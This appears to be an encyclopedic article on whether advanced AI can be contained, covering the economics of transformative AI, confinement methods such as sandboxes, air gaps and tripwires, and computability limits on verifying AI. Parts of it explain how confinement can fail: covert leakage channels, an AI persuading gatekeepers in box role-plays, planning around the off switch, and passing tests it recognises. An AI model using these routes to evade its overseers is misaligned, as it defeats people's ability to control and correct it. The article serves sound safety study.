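# Could advanced AI be contained, and what follows if it cannot be or if it can be used safely

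## What containment means, and the two branches of the question

AI containment is the effort to keep powerful artificial intelligence, or the ability to build it, within limits that people set. Much of the writing about it is about whether humanity would survive a failure. Other writers ask who would own the machines, receive the income and make the rules if the technology worked as intended. Together, these concerns form an argument that most people may end up with little income and little say whether powerful AI cannot be contained or people find a way to use it safely, even if humanity survives.

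By December 2026 AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision and have made major breakthroughs in mathematics, though they do not yet do every job. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, and that developers must now slow it so that work on the risks can keep up. His warning carries some weight because he heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks that AI far beyond the best human minds could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's write-up of a June 2026 podcast interview. The write-up also notes that there is no compelling evidence that the companies' safety plans will work for AI that capable.

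### Fences, licences and temperament

The word "containment" came to AI from other fields. As Axios noted in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), it was once the byword for the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, and today people mostly hear it in connection with nuclear power. A reactor's containment building holds in its contents, while the Cold War policy aimed to stop something from spreading. Writers on AI use the word in both senses, and often conflate them with a third idea, alignment.

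Containing an AI means limiting what it can sense, send out and act on, so that it can affect the world only as its keepers allow. Containment is like a high fence around a dangerous dog, which restrains that particular dog whatever it wants to do. A simple case is running a program on a computer with no network connection.

The town council might instead allow only licensed keepers to breed or own such dogs. This doesn't make any individual dog safer, and an unlicensed breeder in the next valley can undo it. Containment of the technology means keeping the ability to build or run powerful AI from spreading beyond those permitted to have it. This requires guarding know-how, trained models and compute (the hardware and running time that developers need to train and run AI).

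A family might instead raise a dog that has no wish to bite anyone. Alignment likewise means that an AI's aims fit those of the people it serves, whereas containment restrains it from outside. An aligned AI doesn't need to be contained, at least for as long as it stays aligned, and a contained AI may still be very badly aligned. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) makes the same distinction, defining containing as "secure and control" and aligning as making a system care enough about humans not to harm them. Suleyman, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and later led Microsoft's superintelligence team, holds that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do both, all the time.

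The phrase "the people it serves" doesn't specify which people. A guard dog devoted to its owner is aligned with its owner but may still threaten the postman. Similarly, an AI can perfectly obey the company that runs it and do nothing for anyone else.

"AI cannot be contained" can refer to the technology or to a particular system, and it can be true of one but not the other. If a company publishes a trained model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so the technology is not contained. Yet a copy on a disconnected laptop in a locked room may be contained, because it has no way to affect anything outside. Conversely, a laboratory might hold the only copy of a system that can get past every safeguard, in which case the technology has not spread but the system is not contained.

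Claims about containment also depend on which AI the speaker means. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". His doubt is a reason to worry, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. Even someone who accepts his warning could believe that people can confine this year's models, or that governments could stop anyone from building such a superintelligence.

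### Terms for the machines and for the economy

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) specifies that this includes economic, scientific and military ability. In September 2026, however, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella reports that the order takes its definition from an existing statute on AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That would seem to include a spam filter, so a federal "Super Intelligence" programme need not involve superintelligence in the usual sense.

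In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) define transformative AI (TAI) as AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and so automate labour fully. They also quote an older definition by the analyst Holden Karnofsky, who defines TAI by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI might meet Karnofsky's definition but not the first one if it upends the economy and still leaves some jobs to people. The full-automation definition is the relevant one here because the economic half of the argument depends on human work no longer being needed.

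TAI need not be superintelligent. A machine slightly better than the best plumber, the best lawyer and the best worker in every other occupation would be transformative without being vastly cleverer than any person. This distinction matters because fears that nobody could confine an AI are mostly about superintelligence, whereas fears about wages require only TAI and could come true even if every system were safely contained.

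The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. If a bakery has 100 left after paying for flour and power, and pays 60 of it in wages, its labour share is 60%. Total wages can rise even as the labour share falls. If an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while its labour share drops from 60% to 10%, total wages rise from 60 to 100. Workers become poorer in absolute terms only if the share falls faster than the economy grows.

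An economic settlement is the lasting arrangement of who owns productive assets, who receives income and who can change the rules. Without a say in the rules, a person might live well on a monthly payment from the owners of the machines but have no way to object if it stopped.

### The argument, step by step

The argument has seven steps. Each one comes with what it needs in order to hold.

1. AI becomes transformative. For that, no essential task may remain that only a person can do. This includes work with the hands, so robots have to catch up with software.

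2. People then either fail to restrain such AI or learn to use it safely. On the uncontained branch, powerful AI acts without people being able to restrain it, whether or not it is hostile. On the safe-use branch, people get the benefits of powerful AI while it reliably does what its operators want. The step needs these to be the only serious possibilities, and as it stands they are not.

3. On the uncontained branch, success means that people survive because the AIs are not hostile. It does not mean that people are in charge: the AIs decide how to use the machines and who gets the output. Here the AIs' lack of hostility has to be permanent, even when they and humans have uses for the same land and energy. It also has to stop short of generosity, because AIs that cared about people could give them a large income.

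4. On the safe-use branch, success means that AI does what its operators want. The operators can then get their work done without hiring anyone, and wages stop being the way most people get a living. This needs machines that are cheap as well as able, and customers who do not insist on a human nurse or a human band.

5. Income therefore goes to whoever, or whatever, owns the machines. That leaves most people with little only if most people own little, and only if nobody taxes the owners and shares out the proceeds.

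6. Power goes the same way. People whose work nobody needs gain nothing by striking, a point that the 2023 post *The benevolence of the butcher* develops. The step needs votes, courts and laws to lose much of their force once workers have no labour to withhold.

7. So on either branch most people may end up with little income and little say, though they are alive. For this to be a settlement and not merely a bad decade, those who lose out must have no way of reopening the question.

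Step 3 describes the good outcome on its branch, which some people think is very unlikely. Bensinger and colleagues, who set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a research group that has long warned about AI), expect human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. The argument about poverty applies only if they are wrong or the world gets lucky, because otherwise nobody on that branch survives.

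It may look like a coincidence that such different branches lead to the same place. A piece of bookkeeping in Growiec and colleagues makes it less surprising. Let K be the stock of physical capital in an economy, r the income that each unit of it earns, and ζ the fraction that outsiders own. Before tax, the population then receives

(1 − ζ) × r × K

from capital. The outsiders could be foreign investors, or they could be AIs that manage property on their own account. For inequality within the population, as the paper observes, it makes no difference which. On the uncontained branch the danger is that ζ creeps towards 1 as the AIs accumulate machines. On the safe-use branch, taking the world as a whole, people still own everything and ζ is zero, but a few of them may hold nearly all of K. Someone who lives by wages and owns no capital gets nothing from this expression in either case.

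The evidence on how many people are in that position gives step 5 some support. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything. Wealth is more unequal partly because everyone has exactly one brain to hire out, whereas a family can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to its children. These figures describe ownership today, which governments could change before TAI arrives.

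The logic of the argument is sound enough. It has the form of a dilemma: A or B; if A then C; if B then C; therefore C. The problem is that "may" is ambiguous. If it means only that the outcome is possible, the conclusion is easy to establish but gives nobody much reason to act. If it means that the outcome is likely, then every condition in the list has to be likely too, and the doubts compound. If someone is already sure of safe use and gives steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 an 80% chance each, given the steps before, they should put the chance of the bad settlement at about 41%, which is alarming but less than even. Forecasters often lay out such calculations as probability trees.

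### Cases that fall between the branches

The most obvious gap in step 2 is that AI may stay limited. Growiec and colleagues model two versions of this. In one, AI remains a tool that is useless without a person to direct it. In the other, it fully takes over only some essential tasks, and workers move into the remaining jobs, where their labour is scarce and well paid. In both versions inequality rises for a time and then declines towards its level before AI, because human work is still the bottleneck. This result follows more or less directly from the assumption that some essential work needs a human being. It shows how much the argument depends on step 1, since the argument fails if there remains even a small set of human jobs that the economy truly cannot do without.

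Containment may also be temporary. Suleyman points out that a system which keeps improving itself has to be contained and aligned "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for making containment last longer. People would use AI to monitor AI, and would keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never became able to endanger the world. Barak does not think the present course leads there, and he expects people to lose control quickly if it continues. If containment were temporary, the world would start on the safe-use branch and end on the one where AI cannot be contained, and whatever people had settled about ownership in the meantime might not bind the AIs afterwards.

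Both branches could also occur at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks depend heavily on what each developer does. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. With many developers, one company's AI might obey its owners while another's escapes control. Everyone would then face both the concentrated ownership of the safe-use branch and the uncontrolled systems of the uncontained branch, which is arguably worse than either alone.

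An autonomous, well-aligned AI is the hardest case to place. It belongs on the uncontained branch because nobody can restrain it, yet it looks after people. In late 2026 people are disputing this case under the name "handoverism", which Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI with the final say over the future of the species. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone at a big AI laboratory who did not want this outcome, but saw no other option once superintelligence exists and thought it much better than everyone dying. This is only one conversation, but Teslo found the attitude common in San Francisco, and Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover.

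Prominent figures in the industry reject the idea of handing control to AI. Barak wants humans to keep control, and the head of Anthropic has publicly denied favouring a handover, though Williams does not accept the denial. Mowshowitz thinks the denial is sincere but doubts that anyone has a better plan, apart from not building superintelligence. Under a benevolent AI, one half of the either-branch conclusion could hold without the other. People might have all the income they could use, because the AI chose to provide it, but no say in whether it continued to do so.

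## How confinement of an AI system works, and what it costs in usefulness

Programmers were trying to confine untrusted software long before any AI needed confining. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, as a firm might run its payroll through another company's software on a shared computer. Designers already knew how to stop such a program from reading files it had no permission to read. It was harder to stop the program from passing on the data the customer had given it. The customer can see wrong payroll figures, but a leak usually leaves no trace. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

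The obvious routes for a leak are storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner later reads, and legitimate channels, such as the bill. The owner has to see the bill, and the program could encode some of the customer's data in the amount. Lampson also described covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. For example, a program that works harder at some moments than at others slows the whole computer at those moments, and another user can notice. Such a signal may be faint, but even one bit (a single yes or no) per minute comes to 1,440 bits in a day.

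Cutting the program off from every other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even a routine request to the operating system can reveal information. He proposed instead that the customer should determine everything the program sends through the bill and the covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could hold the program to a set pace. Where that took too many resources, the customer could accept some leakage and limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channels would slow computers unreasonably, although the other channels took few resources to close. So confining even simple programs, such as payroll software, could mean accepting slower computers or some leakage.

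Lampson's customer could safely receive the program's answer, and the danger was in what the program sent elsewhere. With a very capable AI, the answer itself may do harm. Lampson's remedy doesn't help with this, because a customer who could determine in advance what the answer should be would have no reason to ask.

### Carrying the problem over to AI

The philosopher David Chalmers considered keeping an AI inside a virtual world, where people could study its behaviour before deciding whether to let it affect their own world. He called the ideal version of this a "leakproof" singularity, a singularity being a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Strictly, no information could get in or out. Information must not get in because an AI that knows about people can work out how to persuade them. But an AI that nobody can observe is useless, and observing it lets out information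 that may change what the observer does. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his critics, Chalmers remarks that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes. He still thought virtual worlds worth using, because they would probably contain early systems for a while and are safer than giving an AI a body.

A less extreme design is the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a system. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with the genie, which carries out commands, and the sovereign, which pursues long-range aims on its own. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* record his view that any of the three could more or less do the work of the others.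 For example, an oracle that supplies blueprints is much like a genie, except that its owners do the building themselves.

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) treated containment as an engineering problem. They wanted a container for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental tasks, before researchers knew what it could do or what its goals were. Researchers would learn whether a system was safe to test mainly by testing it. In the paper's motivating example, a system with no malice aims only for the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. It would treat the game's bugs as part of the game, as some human players already do, and nothing in its aim marks where the game ends and the laboratory's computer begins.

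### The parts of a confined system

An AI's keepers can limit what it learns. They might withhold facts about the staff, human psychology or the hardware. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, point out that this is easier than ordinary secrecy, because the researchers control everything the AI learns from. The approach assumes that they can tell which facts would reveal what they want to hide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has speculated that a superintelligence could infer much of how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued instead that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation.

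Even if George is right, withholding information makes alignment harder. An AI can learn what people value only from information about people, and the same information would help it manipulate them. In practice, developers have given up most of this restriction, since today's leading models learn from enormous quantities of human writing.

Developers can run an AI in a sandbox, which is software that walls a program off from the rest of the machine. A sandbox is secure only if it has no undiscovered flaws. When Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for their 2017 guidelines, every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. Developers can also disconnect the computer from every network, which is called an air gap. Babcock and colleagues also want a container to stop an AI from tampering with the records of a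 test and to ensure that the hardware is clean when the next test begins, and an air gap does neither.

They propose stacking several dissimilar barriers, with alarms between them. If three barriers each failed independently once in a hundred attempts, all three would fail together only once in a million. But the failures are unlikely to be independent, because the same very able adversary would be probing all three barriers and the same tired administrator may have set them up. The true figure could be much closer to one in a hundred.

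Testing the barriers on the AI itself is less informative than it seems. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. If a system may have recognised the test, staying inside its sandbox is weaker evidence of what it would do outside the laboratory.

The people confining an AI can also limit its outputs to a text terminal, a fixed menu of answers, or yes or no. This assumes that a very short answer cannot contain a dangerous plan or a persuasive speech.

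Unintended outputs are the covert channels Lampson described. Running any computer takes time and has physical effects, and both can carry information. Shielding and fixed schedules reduce the leakage, provided somebody has thought of every channel, but Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way" of finding them all in even a moderately complex system. John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's chapter on control for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggests a metal enclosure to block radio signals, then asks how many readers had thought of radio before he mentioned it.

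Confinement also depends on the people who read the AI's answers. A laboratory can let only a few people talk to the AI, and can screen and train them, which makes this easier than most security problems involving staff. It still has to assume that their judgement will hold up against an AI that may be far more persuasive than anyone they have met. They also have to be loyal, since an employee might release an AI on purpose.

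The best-known evidence about persuasion comes from Yudkowsky's AI-box role plays. He played an AI that wanted to get out, somebody else played the gatekeeper, and he persuaded some gatekeepers to release him even though they stood to lose money by it. Babcock and colleagues note that other people have repeated the result. The evidence is weak because there were only a few games and the players volunteered out of existing interest in the question. Yudkowsky also did not publish the transcripts, so outsiders cannot judge whether the same arguments would work on a trained operator who believed that lives were at stake. At most, the games show that text alone can sometimes persuade a person who has resolved to refuse. They do not show how often this would happen, or whether requiring two people's consent would prevent it.

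Brian Clegg objected in a review of Bostrom's book that people could just turn the AI off, and could shut down the power station if they had to, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13*. The objection is strong for a system in a single building, but shutdown works only if somebody notices the trouble in time, everything running the AI is behind the same switch, and the person in charge of the switch is willing to use it. Babcock and colleagues think it is a mistake to rely on this always working, because an AI that understands its situation may plan around the switch. Even without any planning by the AI, people might be unwilling to turn it off. If a hospital depended on the system to run its wards, its managers would want to be very sure before they cut the power.

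### Limiting what an AI can do, or what it aims at

Bostrom divides methods of control into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it aims at. The essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* draws a similar line between an AI's motivations and its options. "Options" is perhaps a better word than "capability" for what a box restricts, since disconnecting an AI limits what it can do without making it less intelligent.

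*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), named for a proof about the limits of computation, includes a table of Bostrom's methods. The table lists boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires under capability control. Boxing covers most of the restrictions described so far. Stunting means running the AI on slow hardware or giving it poor data. Danaher explains that too much stunting leaves just another dumb program, while too little may let the AI overcome its handicap. Even data on one narrow subject, such as the chemistry of peptides, might let the AI infer more about the rest of the world than its keepers realise.

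Tripwires automatically shut the system down when they detect a warning sign, such as an attempt to cross a barrier, a sudden jump in ability, or a suspicious change in the AI's internal processing. They are useful during development, but developers who keep losing a day's work to false alarms will be tempted to disable them.

Incentives are the least obvious item on the list. In one of Bostrom's schemes, the AI aims only to receive secret strings of numbers, which its keepers hand over one at a time as long as it cooperates. The first string is worth 99% of the most the AI could ever gain, the second is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI believes that misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string and all later ones, while cooperating keeps that risk below 1%. Then cooperating is worth more than

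0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

of the maximum, and misbehaving is worth at most 0.98, even if it would otherwise win the AI every string there is. So the AI cooperates, but only just. If it put the risk of misbehaving at 1.5%, misbehaving could be worth as much as 0.985 and the guarantee would be gone. The AI need not expect to be caught, but the scheme does depend on its never putting that risk below 2%. Bostrom adds that the AI might distrust the keepers themselves, who could fall ill, lose power or make mistakes, and might take dangerous precautions against that.

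Danaher finds it confusing that incentives count as capability control, and he has a point, because this scheme works only if someone has first made the AI want the strings. Motivation selection itself includes writing ethical rules into the AI, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and training it to stay within modest limits. More ambitiously, developers could give it a procedure for finding better moral rules than their own, or start from a mind that is already benign, such as a human one, and enhance it. If any of these methods succeeds, the AI is aligned.

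Containment works best when combined with efforts to shape an AI's goals. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues agree with critics that containment is no long-term solution. They want to use it to develop and test AIs that learn what people value and accept correction, because they think developers are very unlikely to get those properties right on the first attempt. On this view, containment mainly gives developers time, and how much depends on how long people can tolerate its inconvenience.

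### What a useful answer costs

Suppose a laboratory asks a confined AI to design a new antibiotic. If chemists make the drug and doctors prescribe it, the AI has changed the bodies of perhaps millions of people, even though it had no network connection and every barrier held. Keeping the design inside the box would prevent this, but then the drug would help no one. An AI affects the world whenever people act on its answers, so confinement cannot eliminate those effects without making the AI useless. It can still slow them down and require a human decision before each one, which is valuable.

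The human decision is a weaker safeguard when the person cannot understand the answer. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky worries about people pursuing merely human strategies with powers that no human could have invented. He asks whether an oracle would consider the consequences of its answers, and whether it would care about them as its users do. Users must foresee the consequences themselves unless the oracle does both, in which case it is already aligned and the box guards against a problem its builders have largely solved. This argument seems right for answers that nobody can evaluate. It is less convincing for the many answers that people can check even though they could not have found them.

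An answer chosen from N equally likely possibilities conveys log₂ N bits. A yes-or-no answer therefore conveys at most one bit, and twenty of them are enough to pick out one item from about a million. Ordinary English carries very roughly one bit per character, so a page of 3,000 characters conveys roughly 3,000 bits. At the same rate, a working program of 10,000 lines with 40 characters each would convey 400,000 bits.

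A yes or no is the safest of these outputs. If an engineer asks whether a bridge will stand, the answer is fairly safe because the engineer wrote the question and already had both courses of action in mind, but a bare "yes" doesn't help anyone check whether it is true. A page of text gives the reader reasoning to follow and calculations to redo, but it also has room for unrequested proposals and appeals to the reader's hopes. People can read a program's code and run tests, but tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A program also keeps acting after people stop looking at it, so installing it on an ordinary computer lets part of the AI's work operate outside confinement.

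A long output is not always hard to check. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small and well-understood program can check every step, even if the proof runs to thousands of pages and no person could have found it. The check establishes only that the theorem follows from its assumptions, and people still have to decide what to do with the theorem. Proofs are still the best case for confinement, because people can get something very valuable from the AI without having to trust it. The antibiotic is a worse case, because a trial can show that it cures infections this year but can't as easily show how it will affect patients in twenty years.

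Babcock and colleagues grade containment by what it costs developers. Light containment, such as firewalls and ordinary sandboxes, is cheap and convenient, but they think it is unlikely to suffice for a superintelligence. Medium containment might use special hardware or constant outside supervision, and responsible developers might accept it if it kept their costs within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment, such as allowing only a few yes-or-no answers, might suffice but would cripple the AI as a product, and they expect any developer who used it in a competitive race to fall behind. Developers therefore have the least reason to adopt the containment most likely to hold. Customers already pay for AI that carries out long tasks by itself, whereas an oracle only answers questions.

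*Superintelligence 13* infers that a controlled AI may be overtaken by somebody else's uncontrolled one. It also suggests that this could be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its owners' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. Whether it could do either depends largely on how much of the work people want from AI resembles the proof and how much resembles the antibiotic.

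## What computability theory proves about containment, and what it does not

A laboratory would need far fewer barriers around an AI if it could check every program in advance, whether the AI itself or something the AI had written, and run only the harmless ones. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no such checker can be right about every program. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, applies that result to superintelligence, and the journal version drew a lot of press attention in 2021. Its central theorem is correct but much weaker than the title.

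### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts up to ten stops, while one that counts upwards from one until it reaches zero never does. The halting problem is to determine, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year may yet stop.

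In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single procedure can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every case. Suppose that somebody has written such a procedure and called it Halts. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

- run Halts to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text;
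- if the answer is yes, loop forever;
- if the answer is no, stop.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and it stops if Halts predicts that it will run forever. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Turing's proof is about an idealised computer with unlimited memory, now called a Turing machine, which can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can. The contradiction does not depend on how Halts works, so a cleverer checker would not help. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that even a superintelligence would face the same limit. It would be a physical device, and nothing in known physics lets a device compute what a Turing machine cannot.

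### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca and colleagues make the checker's job as easy as they can. They suppose that people have agreed exactly what counts as harm and can write a flawless control strategy as a program. It has two parts:

- Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it would not. For a superintelligence, D may be as complicated as the state of the world.
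- Control(R, D) runs Harm(R, D), then blocks R if the result is "true" and lets it run if the result is "false".

On their definition, a machine is containable only if a control strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Keeping the machine switched off does not count. This is a much more demanding idea than a locked room, and the proof depends on it:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is right about every program and input.
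2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Write a program, HaltHarm(T, I), that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
3. T cannot hurt anyone by itself, since it only calculates and has no connection to the outside world. So HaltHarm does harm if T stops on I, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Give the text of HaltHarm to Harm, with T and I as the input. (Nobody has to run HaltHarm.) Harm returns "true" exactly when T stops on I.
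5. Harm has now solved the halting problem for T and I, which could have been any machine and any input. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm does not exist. Neither does Control, since blocking exactly the harmful programs would amount to identifying them.

This establishes that no checker works for every program. But a superintelligence would be one program, or one kind of program, which people might be able to check. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any Turing machine, can receive any input that such a machine could, and has at least one harmful action available to it. Most of the dispute is about this assumption. The abstract of the 2016 preprint called containment impossible in principle, and the journal version narrowed the claim slightly to "total containment".

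### Rice's theorem

Halting and harm are examples of a more general result. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived, because being superintelligent would be another such property.

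Fox objects that Rice's theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, not how the machine gets from one to the other. Some questions about how a machine works are easy to answer, such as how many internal states it has. If being intelligent or contained depends partly on how a machine works, Rice's theorem alone does not show that either property is undecidable.

This correction is fair, but it does little to reduce concern about harm, which depends mostly on the machine's output. The HaltHarm argument also works without Rice's theorem. Fox's distinction is more useful to people designing rules. For example, a very simple checker can decide whether a program's text contains an instruction to open a network connection, which is a property of the code.

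### Every program, and one program in particular

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the theorem but rejects the lesson that many popular summaries drew from it. It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, even though nobody can predict every program. Engineers go much further with formal verification, in which they write down exactly what a program should do and then prove mathematically that its code does it. They have verified an operating system this way.

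Alfonseca and colleagues thought formal verification suitable for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but not for a superintelligence that takes in the state of the world. They have a point about machines that run arbitrary programs, and the comparison with Pythagoras does not refute it. Suppose R is such a machine and can take a harmful action. Even though R is a single program that never changes, no procedure can tell for every input D whether R will do harm, because D may contain HaltHarm.

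CSER replies that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary code, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. This is possible in principle, but many of today's AI agents write and run programs, and much of their usefulness comes from that. A better answer is that a system that can run any program is unpredictable in some respects but can still be provably reliable in others. An operating system, for example, runs programs that its designers have never seen, including badly behaved ones. Engineers can still prove that it stops one program from overwriting another's memory, because this depends on the operating system's own code and not on what the other programs attempt.

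*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than Alfonseca and colleagues did. It argues from Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's work on unprovable statements that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. CSER's remark about people is a good reply. A person with pencil and paper could carry out the steps of any program, but we hardly think this makes people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to calculate for reasons.

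Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that if people cannot work out how even tiny machines behave, they surely cannot do so for a superintelligence. Their example is the "busy beaver", the Turing machine of a given size that leaves the most marks on its tape before stopping. In 2016 nobody had identified it even for machines with five working states, because about 40 of them seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although no general procedure for finding busy beavers exists.

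Today's AI is still hard to verify. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has an exact description of what it should do, which a proof would need. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unforeseen consequences and that this is a great potential source of risk. These difficulties are practical, though, and better methods might reduce them.

### Machines that are certain to stop

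If trouble comes from programs that may never finish, developers could build only programs that are guaranteed to finish, as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper assumes that people have already written a judge, J(i, o), which returns "true" if the output o is acceptable for the input i. No verifier can tell for every AI whether all its outputs would pass the judge, because a programmer could write an AI that runs the verifier on itself and misbehaves if the verifier approves it. But developers can avoid needing such a verifier by starting from simple parts with known properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties.

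An ordinary neural network meets the stopping requirement because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a verifier could in theory test them all. The question is therefore decidable, but testing every input is impossible in practice. A message of 1,000 characters with eight bits each would require about 10^2408 tests. Melo and colleagues suggest a filter instead. The judge checks each output, and the system replaces any that fail with a harmless stock answer. Every output that leaves the system then passes the judge, but the filter requires extra computing and makes some answers useless.

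Agents complicate this, because an agent feeds a model's output back in as its next input, and the loop may never end. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), proposes a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. There should be few enough final states, perhaps about 32, for human specialists to examine each one. Melo and colleagues add that stopping does not make an AI aligned, but only makes it possible to determine whether it is.

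Most of the difficulty now lies in judging the machine's output. If the output is a program, the judge has to work out what that program will do, which is the original problem unless the new program is also required to stop. If the output is a drug, the judge has to foresee its effects on patients. The output can also keep having effects after the machine stops. An agent that shuts down every evening and leaves notes for the next morning's run is in effect running a loop that a counter inside a single run cannot end.

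Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite machine is safe, although it may take impossibly long. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can settle whether a safety property holds across all possible finite machines. An AI that rewrites itself may become a different machine, so certifying its current version is not enough.

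Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. The paper counts a program that never produces any output as unsafe. Suppose the rule keeps that program unsafe and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Then no procedure can tell, for every program, whether its status as safe or unsafe will survive the change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. The paper concludes that no algorithm can certify lasting safety until a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

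That conclusion goes further than the theorem. The theorem covers all programs, safe and unsafe, whereas a developer who holds a certificate already knows that the present version is safe. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rule produces successors that can answer no input except possibly 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so anyone who knows the rule can tell what will happen to a safe program. Other rules do make the outcome undecidable, even for a safe program. If the successor is safe only when the present version would eventually finish some unrelated calculation, knowing that the present version is safe does not help determine whether the successor will be.

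Developers could also have an outside program block every new version that did not come with a checkable proof of its safety. The system would miss many good improvements whose safety it could not prove, but the guarantee would carry over from each version to the next. Gumbau Mezquita claims only that no algorithm can certify once and for all that self-modifying systems will stay safe, not that they are unsafe.

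### What a gatekeeper can confirm

The question of how much checking remains possible has a more exact answer in Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can read the code and can take as long as it needs. It must back every verdict with a certificate, meaning a piece of finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules, each on its own, with these results:

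| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

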